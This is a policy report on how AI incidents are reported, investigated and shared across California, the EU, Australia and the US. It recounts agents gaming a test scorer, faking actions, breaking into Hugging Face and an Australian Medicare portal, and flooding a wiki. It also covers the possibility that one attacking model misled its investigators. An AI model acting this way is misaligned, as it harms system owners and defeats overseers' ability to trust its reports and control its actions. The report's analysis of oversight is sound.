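A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects someone from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that developers will hold back information that might increase their legal exposure, and that a regulator could solve this by shielding them from liability that arises from taking part. For voluntary schemes, it also proposes a bond that developers would pay at the start and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

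The AI governance guidelines that India's government issued in November 2025 propose a national database of AI incidents for learning from harm, with no penalties for those who report. Cybersecurity incidents fall under stricter rules. Organizations must report them to the national response team within six hours, and failing to comply is an offence. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, the incident could fall under both systems.

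Critics object that a safe harbour would let a careless company escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it. A developer that knew its test environment was insecure and ran the test anyway could file a report the next day and be immune. The company would also have less reason to spend money on prevention.

The aviation schemes suggest an answer, because their protection is limited. Neither covers accidents. The American one excludes deliberate violations, and the Danish one excludes sabotage and errors due to drink or drugs. Their success is therefore evidence for protecting people who report near misses and honest mistakes, but it is little evidence about whether to protect a company whose model has hurt someone. The schemes also protect individuals, who rarely choose the conditions they work under, whereas an AI developer decides how much to spend on safety.

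A safe harbour for AI could work the same way. It could waive fines for promptly reported near misses, bar a company from dismissing the engineer who wrote the report, and leave victims free to sue. Officials could still act on evidence they obtained independently of the report. A company that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a different kind of safe harbour, for outside researchers who test AI models. Companies can suspend these researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them, often because the terms of service forbid testing that reveals faults. Protecting the researchers would make it more likely that somebody discovers an unreported problem, without disadvantaging companies that report.

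### What an authority can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it to the governor, legislators, or other state and federal agencies. SB 53 does not let the office inspect a company's logs or order repairs. The attorney general can investigate under other laws, and Mission Local reports that Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI with little success.

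Most other governments have similar limits. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI there have the power to act on their findings.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as an experiment in producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. Verification requires officials who can sort incoming reports and outsiders who can test a company's account. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to improve its ability to assess models and the flow of information about serious incidents. One co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

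The European Commission has far stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes and restrict the model's sale. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before the public learned of them. In October the AI Office sent them formal requests for information about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, and received their replies on 24 November.

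Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The likely charge is that they failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The companies could invoke the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

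Other developers will notice that the two companies that informed the Commission may be the first to face formal proceedings. The alleged fault lies in how they assessed risk, and if a regulator ignored such faults whenever a company reported them, companies could abuse that protection, as critics of safe harbours fear. Reducing fines for companies that report themselves would be a reasonable compromise. Under the AI Act, national authorities setting fines for high-risk systems are to consider whether the company reported the infringement itself, but the article on fines for general-purpose models does not list that factor.

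### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

No law required OpenAI to let anyone examine the breach, but it invited METR and Redwood Research to do so. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

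OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

The investigation produced facts that a short notice to a regulator would not contain. Contrary to early accounts, METR found that the agents could already generate the answers to the test, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The agents had faked actions in about 7% of their records, all on a small scale.

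The agreement also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, whether OpenAI's own inquiry was sound, and whether its repairs were adequate. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. But by OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent in late May using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and the company did not understand what this implied. The investigators could not ask who had known about it or why testing continued.

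On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. While repairing the system, its staff cleared the message board, then resumed testing. The main attack began days later. GovAI recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve. This would apply here, since investigators cannot study messages that engineers have deleted for ordinary reasons.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from cases it marked, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. Because there was so much material, the investigators had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and could not rule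 out that it had misled them.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that comes with any investigation by invitation. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and this influenced their decisions during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI acted in good faith in one important respect. It first supplied about 285 selected records, and when METR pointed out the gaps, it invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 chosen by a simple search, though it could have refused. In comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader who found the limits on the investigation surprising still gave OpenAI credit for letting the investigators come back twice.

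Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describe the broader terms that Anthropic offered for METR's investigation of Anthropic's own incidents.

| | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which both sides can extend |
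| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July | Includes records from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Access to staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Systems | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | From October, access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | No prior approval; limited cuts, such as customer data |

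A company can be diligent and still report too few incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found three incidents. It then realized that it had overlooked a set of sessions, which contained a fourth incident, from January. This gave Anthropic a practical reason to want outside help.

GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to its developer, and a plan, checked by officials, for fixing each failure. It notes that the EU, despite its stronger powers, requires neither an outside investigation nor the sharing of lessons with other developers. American air accident investigations offer a model for protecting candour while still holding people responsible. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates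 and publishes its findings but imposes no penalties, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case from the underlying facts.

### The dispute over voluntary disclosure

In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a framework for publishing cases of *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The framework covers every stage from development to public use, and a case need not have harmed anyone (AFP, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency*, 2026). Any employee can flag a case, and technical staff decide what to do with it (Kobie, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). By mid-October the company had published 19 cases. Nobody has shown that California's law would have required it to report any of them.

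OpenAI's disclosures can be candid. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI disclosed that the model had questioned whether this was ethical, and that the AI system grading its work had marked some of the resulting answers correct. The second disclosure is useful to other developers because it suggests that training may have rewarded the misconduct. A lawyer preparing a report for a regulator might well have left that detail out. In the CBS News article *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says that OpenAI's framework could push other developers to make similar disclosures, but notes that it "remains internal and voluntary".

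The strongest evidence against relying on companies' goodwill to report incidents is one that OpenAI chose not to disclose. Outside researchers found that its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their report in early September, and promised a disclosure framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Until then it had treated misalignment as a research question. Outsiders were also first to make the Hugging Face breach public, since Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

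OpenAI also decides how much to disclose. It did not name the government website, and its report on the Hugging Face breach omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or published them months later. According to Kobie, OpenAI warned that the cases do not show how often misalignment occurs.

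The delays have two causes, which call for different remedies. All four cases that OpenAI added in October had happened in June. It learned of three only in August or September, so no reporting deadline could have revealed them sooner, though better monitoring might have. It apparently knew about the fourth earlier, and a duty to report near misses within 15 days would have brought it to officials before the autumn.

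## Notifying other countries of an AI incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government found out in September. California and the EU already had reporting rules in force, but reports under those rules go to Californian and European officials. None of the rules clearly requires anyone to warn a foreign government whose systems an AI agent has attacked.

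### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent, in an internal test, how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the agent was supposed to use published statistics. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, it found a flaw in the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It used the flaw to run its own instructions on the server, read internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

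In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to establish who knew what and when.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
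| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

Accounts that use the American date of the breach, 18 June, count 84 days to the email instead of 83.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing "billions" of test and training runs and found the breach. It then waited another 29 days to tell Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. During those 29 days, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who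 did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had.

OpenAI sent its notice to a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not notice it for almost 36 hours. The agency has also been slow to report its own data breaches, taking at least 50 days to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of the 165 it reported over seven years, according to a federal audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

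OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the inquiry that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Australian law requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The country's cybersecurity act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) also requires businesses to report ransomware payments. But these duties fall on the victim of an attack, and in this case the victim did not know it had been attacked.

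Foreign rules would not have helped much. Nobody was hurt, so California's law probably did not apply. A report under the EU's Code of Practice would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty to tell Australia.

Criminal law was no better suited to the case. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had intention or knowledge, because an AI agent legally can have neither. The lawyer Blaine Hattie calls that "very difficult" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

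### What Australia proposed

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the OpenAI breach. They include requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 and has not yet announced how many hours or days companies will have to report an incident.

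In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Notice would then depend less on the company's own choice. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the committee's final report, companies that train their models abroad could meet the Australian requirements through the international network of government AI safety institutes. The summary adds that regulators could not use the information in a mandatory report to impose a penalty, though they could still investigate independently.

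That protection may conflict with another idea in the government's review, a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. A company that reports promptly might be giving prosecutors their first evidence against it. If the protection binds regulators but not prosecutors, lawyers will advise companies to say as little as possible.

Australia also has influence over these companies that many countries lack. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy computing power from large Australian data centres that are still awaiting clearance, and both told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting law. A small country with no such projects could pass the same law but might have more trouble enforcing it. If every country passed its own law, a company would have to work out which countries its agents had affected and notify each one separately. OpenAI has already notified "dozens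 of third parties" about what its models did.

### The parts of an international system

Another arrangement, modeled on the health regulations, would have the developer report first to its own government. The government would then notify an international body, which would inform other states. Several proposals contain parts of this system.

The Future Society, an AI governance organization, held a closed session in London in December 2025 with 36 experts from 12 countries. The resulting paper, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. It also recommends national incident databases, and shared repositories that multilateral institutions would set up so that countries can spot patterns early. These ideas had notable support among the experts, but not consensus.

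In September 2026, a declaration by 22 countries called for states to exchange information on serious incidents and asked the United Nations to consider an international structure that could set and check standards and convene governments, according to the Russian-language article *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (2026). Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* lists Australia, Canada, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission among the signatories.

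Gomez and colleagues designed their escalation test to decide which incidents need an international response, so it provides triggers for notifying other countries. The test includes a short list of incidents that qualify automatically, modelled on WHO's.

| Part | Under the health regulations | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| National contact point | An office that WHO can reach at any hour | An office that developers and foreign governments can reach at any hour, perhaps in a safety institute |
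| Always-notify list | Smallpox, wild polio, new human influenza, SARS | Help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, loss of control (Gomez and colleagues) |
| Test for other events | Two "yes" answers to four questions | Questions on severity, containment across borders and near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere (Gomez and colleagues) |
| Body that receives notices | WHO | The structure in the 22-country declaration, or a shared repository (The Future Society) |
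| Unofficial reports | WHO may use any source | The body may act on press reports and the work of outside researchers |
| Verification | A state must answer or acknowledge a request within 24 hours | The body asks a government, which must question the developer |
| Confidentiality | Limits on what WHO may pass on | Governments keep details of a security flaw private until someone has repaired it |

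The Medicare breach would probably have passed the health regulations' test, with two "yes" answers. It was unusual, because it may have been the first time an AI agent broke into a foreign government's site on its own, and it crossed a border. Its impact was not serious, since the agent saw only aggregate statistics and internal files. If OpenAI had told an American contact point on 12 August, and officials there had met the regulations' deadlines, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived.

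A staffed contact point in Canberra would also have saved most of the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. It is probably the cheapest part of the system to build, and governments could set one up without a treaty. Neither change would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A health ministry can test patients and trace their contacts itself, but when an AI agent misbehaves, the government of the developer's country depends on the company to report it. The United States has no federal law that generally requires such reports. A treaty would therefore have to require each country to pass such a law, much as the International Health Regulations require countries to set up domestic reporting systems.

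Companies could instead report directly to the international body, even where their home government had passed no law. But the body would have no power over a company that did not report. The developers in the best-known incidents of 2026 are American, so a system without the United States would miss most of the events that have made governments want one.

Sometimes nobody can tell whose agent was involved in an incident. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, who found AI agents posting on a German wiki, had no access to any company's systems. They inferred a link to OpenAI, partly because roughly half the accounts had names that implied one, according to the technology site TNW. A German official with only the wiki's records could have confirmed that something odd was happening, but could not have determined which government to ask about it.

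A country could report an AI incident without knowing its source, as states do with disease outbreaks of unknown cause. Few countries have frontier developers, so the body receiving the report could send all of them the same verification request, and each government could ask its companies to search their logs. This search would still miss an agent running on a downloaded open model.

The speed at which models spread is a more serious problem for the test. An outbreak usually takes days or weeks to reach another country, so it is useful to ask whether it will. For a popular chatbot, the answer is nearly always "yes", because it is in use almost everywhere from the day of its release. Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem with psychological harm to chatbot users. Their cross-border criteria were always met, so they could not distinguish a new emergency from normal conditions. It works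 better to ask whether containment needs help from other countries, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, wherever the users are, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

Early warning can also be useful after a model has spread, because other companies may have the same failure in their logs without having noticed it, as was the case when the Hugging Face breach became public.

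Governments also have stronger reasons for secrecy about AI incidents than about most diseases. A full account of the Medicare breach would reveal a weakness in an Australian server and something about the hacking ability of an American model that was not for sale. A government that sees AI as a military asset will not want to describe that ability to a rival. The country receiving the notice may also want secrecy. The emails released in Canberra show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and Albanese suggested that the government withheld the full review for national security reasons.

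Early outbreak notices met resistance as well. Governments long concealed cholera to protect their trade, although the older health regulations required them to report it. China told WHO about SARS in February 2003, some three months after the first cases. Two years later, states agreed to let WHO act on unofficial reports about their own territory. This suggests that governments might accept such a system, but SARS had by then killed hundreds of people and hurt economies across Asia. The Medicare breach did little damage, and Albanese called its direct implications minor.

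Governments also don't agree on how to rate an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI incidents have no standard classification, which makes it hard to compare how countries and companies sort them. A government might consider an incident trivial even if another government reported it as severe.

The lack of a scale need not delay a treaty. The International Health Regulations have no scale and use yes-or-no questions instead, which work imperfectly. In 1986, states agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents, four years before they had an international scale for rating them. A short list of incidents that countries must always report would avoid much of the need for a scale, but someone would first have to define "loss of control".

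### The nuclear convention and Article 78(5)

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. A state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The duty covers private facilities under the state's jurisdiction, so a similar rule could cover AI companies, and it can begin before anyone is hurt. But states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar exception for military systems. States also know that their neighbours will detect a large radioactive release. Governments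 have no equivalent way to detect incidents involving AI agents, so a state that broke an AI treaty would be less likely to be caught.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act offers a narrower route, allowing the European Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU once both sides have agreed on how to protect it. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this channel because the AI Office will receive reports that bear on American security. The exchange needs no new treaty, and each side can choose partners it trusts. The AI Office can also demand documents from companies, so it may have more to share than a body that depends on what governments send it. But the article doesn't require exchange, sets no deadline, and doesn't cover countries that have no agreement with the EU. Some American state laws also restrict what officials may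 share from companies' assessments of models they use internally.

### What exists now

The OECD has gone furthest toward a common reporting form. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its reporting framework is meant as a global benchmark for reports from any country or industry. If governments adopted it, an Australian and an American report on the same event could at least contain the same fields, but the framework does not require anyone to file a report. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the press, but it cannot require a government to confirm or deny a story the monitor has found.

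The 22-country declaration is not binding either, and it contains no thresholds or sanctions. Information Age describes Australia's fellow signatories as middle powers, which excludes the United States and China, the two countries that train most frontier models.

No agreement in force appears to oblige one government to tell another about an AI incident as such. Older treaties cover some of the worst outcomes. A state would have to notify WHO of an outbreak even if someone had designed the pathogen with a chatbot's help, and the nuclear convention would cover a reactor accident whatever software had caused it. For a break-in like the one at Medicare, the company decides whom to tell. OpenAI has said that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment and that OpenAI is working with dozens of regulators around the world, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI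 acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

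## How reporting duties end or shrink

Governments usually end or shrink reporting duties without repealing them. They may postpone the starting date, raise the reporting threshold, withdraw from the body that receives the reports, or bar a state from enforcing its own rule. Each change leaves a different gap in incident counts, so readers need to know which one occurred.

| How the duty lapses | Example | Position in December 2026 | Effect on the record |
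|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Safety reports under US Executive Order 14110 | Ended in January 2025 | Compulsory reports stop and only volunteers continue |
| Replacement before the start | Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Rewritten in May 2026 | The original series never begins |
| Postponement | EU rules for high-risk systems | Start in December 2027 at the earliest | The series begins late |
| Narrowing | US crash-reporting order | In force in a shorter form until April 2028 | The series continues under a different definition |
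| Withdrawal from a treaty body | The United States and WHO | Left in January 2026 | Notifications probably remain compulsory, with weaker contact |
| Override by federal law | State duties under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | State series would stop before a federal one began |

### Revocation

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. These were not incident reports, but a bad test result can be the earliest record of behaviour that later causes an incident. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President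 Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The duty came from an executive order, so the next president could end it without Congress. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks and was also created by executive order, ended the same month. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were studying Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A duty that Congress writes into law is much harder to remove.

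The government still received some information. A federal institute continued to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements made in 2024. Shortly before 4 June 2026, Trump signed a new order that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A voluntary record is not directly comparable with the mandatory one it follows, because companies with worrying results have the most reason not to take part. In this case, outsiders could not measure how much information was lost, because companies had sent the earlier reports to the government in confidence.

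### Duties that never began

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had discriminated against people, for instance in hiring. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said that the new act removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The 2024 reporting duty never took effect, so Colorado has no reports under it to compare with whatever follows.

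A Utah bill would have required large frontier developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but it never became law. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate after passing a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the dispute. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

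The EU has delayed its reporting duty for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. Article 73 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. There are reasonable grounds for the delay. The technical standards that companies need were late, and the Commission's guidance on what counts as a serious incident is still a draft, so companies reporting in 2026 would have interpreted the law in many different ways. But companies are already using AI to screen job applicants and rank emergency calls, and most incidents during those 16 months will not be recorded under Article 73. The reporting duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, were not delayed.

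Once Article 73 applies, reports will probably rise for a year or two as providers learn the rules, even if the systems become no more dangerous. If it had applied earlier, providers would have finished learning the rules sooner.

### A narrower crash order

The US has narrowed its order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles but kept it in force. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, issued the current version on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2025) contains the new terms, and *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the reasons for them.

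| | Original order | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious crash | 1 day | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Serious for both kinds of system | Serious only for automated driving systems |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Reportable if it damaged property | Damage must exceed $1,000, unless the car crashed alone or struck something |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
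| Updates | On the tenth day | When a company receives important new information |
| A month without crashes | Company files a statement | No statement |

After reading thousands of reports, NHTSA concluded that minor bumps seldom led to useful investigations. It estimates that reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, and that ending some categories of work saved 5,639 hours. It received 14 comments on whether to keep the order, mostly in favour. Some asked for more reporting, but NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

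The changes create a *structural break*, a jump in a data series caused by a change in how events are counted. Suppose that automated driving systems have 100 crashes in May 2025 and 100 in July. In May, two companies both report the same 20 crashes, so NHTSA receives 120 reports. In July, the duplicates disappear, and companies don't have to report 15 of the crashes because someone bumped a stationary car and did less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA receives 85 reports, 29% fewer than in May, although the number of crashes is the same.

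Dropping duplicate reports improved the record because the number of reports is now closer to the number of crashes. But without the monthly statements, officials can no longer tell whether a company that files no reports had no crashes to report or failed to report them.

Crash classifications have also changed. Some companies had reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. NHTSA used to sort crashes by what a car was equipped with and now sorts them by which system was engaged. Crashes involving a car with both kinds of system can therefore move from one chart to the other without any change in how the car drives.

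An analyst can reduce these problems by counting crashes instead of reports, and by using only the categories that both versions treat alike: deaths, hospital visits, air bag deployments, and collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. This leaves fewer crashes to count, but a fall in the count is much more likely to reflect a real decline in these crashes.

The order's reporting duty lasts three years from the date of issue, so it ends on 24 April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. The Paperwork Reduction Act also limits the duty, because nobody has to answer a federal request for information unless it carries a valid approval number from the White House budget office. That office gave its last three-year approval on 6 March 2023. NHTSA published its first renewal notice on 4 March 2026, two days before the approval was due to expire, and in May it was asking for a "reinstatement",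 the term for renewing an approval that has run out. A company facing a fine for failing to report a crash that spring might have tried to use the lapse as a defence.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation. The reporting duty would then have no three-year limit, and a later administration could abolish it only after public comment. NHTSA would still need the paperwork approval.

### Leaving a treaty body

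In January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave WHO, and its membership ended in January 2026. In July 2025 it also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations.

The United States left WHO and rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations, but neither step clearly ended its duty to notify WHO of outbreaks. A state can be a party to the Regulations without belonging to WHO, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are. Such a state can withdraw from the Regulations on six months' notice, but there is no rule for a state that joined as a member and then left. The more likely reading is that the United States remains bound by the 2005 text until it gives that separate notice. If so, it must still notify WHO of outbreaks and answer requests for verification. Rejecting the amendments exempted it only from the newer obligations, such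 as creating a National IHR Authority and consulting WHO about events that officials cannot yet assess.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered its staff to stop working with WHO in January 2025, but that November the United States still notified WHO of the first known human infection with H5N5 bird flu. Formal notifications continue, though WHO has probably lost much of the everyday contact that let its staff hear about events before a notification. If American notifications fell now, outsiders could not easily tell whether the country was having fewer outbreaks or had become less willing to report them.

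A treaty on AI incidents could specify how long a state must keep notifying after it withdraws. Under the nuclear notification convention, a state that withdraws remains bound for one year.

### The bill that would override the states

*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress has not yet used it against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration has tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that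 the Commission has no such power.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, poses a more serious threat to the state reporting duties because a federal statute can certainly override them. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, one of which is incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause may also cover existing laws, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets.

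In exchange, the bill would create a federal reporting duty that is stronger in several ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Fines could reach $1 million per day of violation and would apply to every frontier developer, whereas California can fine only the large ones. Developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

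The bill could leave a gap in reporting because it sets no starting date for section 9. The ban on state duties would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for reports. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the channel might not open until 28 August. If thieves copied a model's weights in April and used them in an attack that injured people, the developer would no longer have to tell the three states, and there would be no federal office ready to take its report. Only one federal reporting duty could apply immediately, because it needs no new channel. It requires a developer to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

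Once federal reports began, they would probably outnumber the old state reports because the federal definition is wider. The combined record would show some incidents, then none for up to six months, then more than before, even if the actual number of incidents stayed the same.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary narrow the reporting duty by raising the threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lower the threshold. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models using less computing power than that, they would no longer have to report unless Congress changed the law.

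H.R. 9925 went to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already rewriting the bill and released an outline on 19 November that proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state rules and leave stronger ones in place. According to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting, and Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes.

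Someone would have to decide which state rules are stronger than the federal ones. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours, and all three states define a reportable incident more narrowly than the bill does. Their reporting duties would probably be preempted even if federal law set only a floor. Penalties are harder to rank because New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the bill allows up to $1 million per day. A court might have to compare the laws clause by clause, and a company could delay reporting in the meantime.

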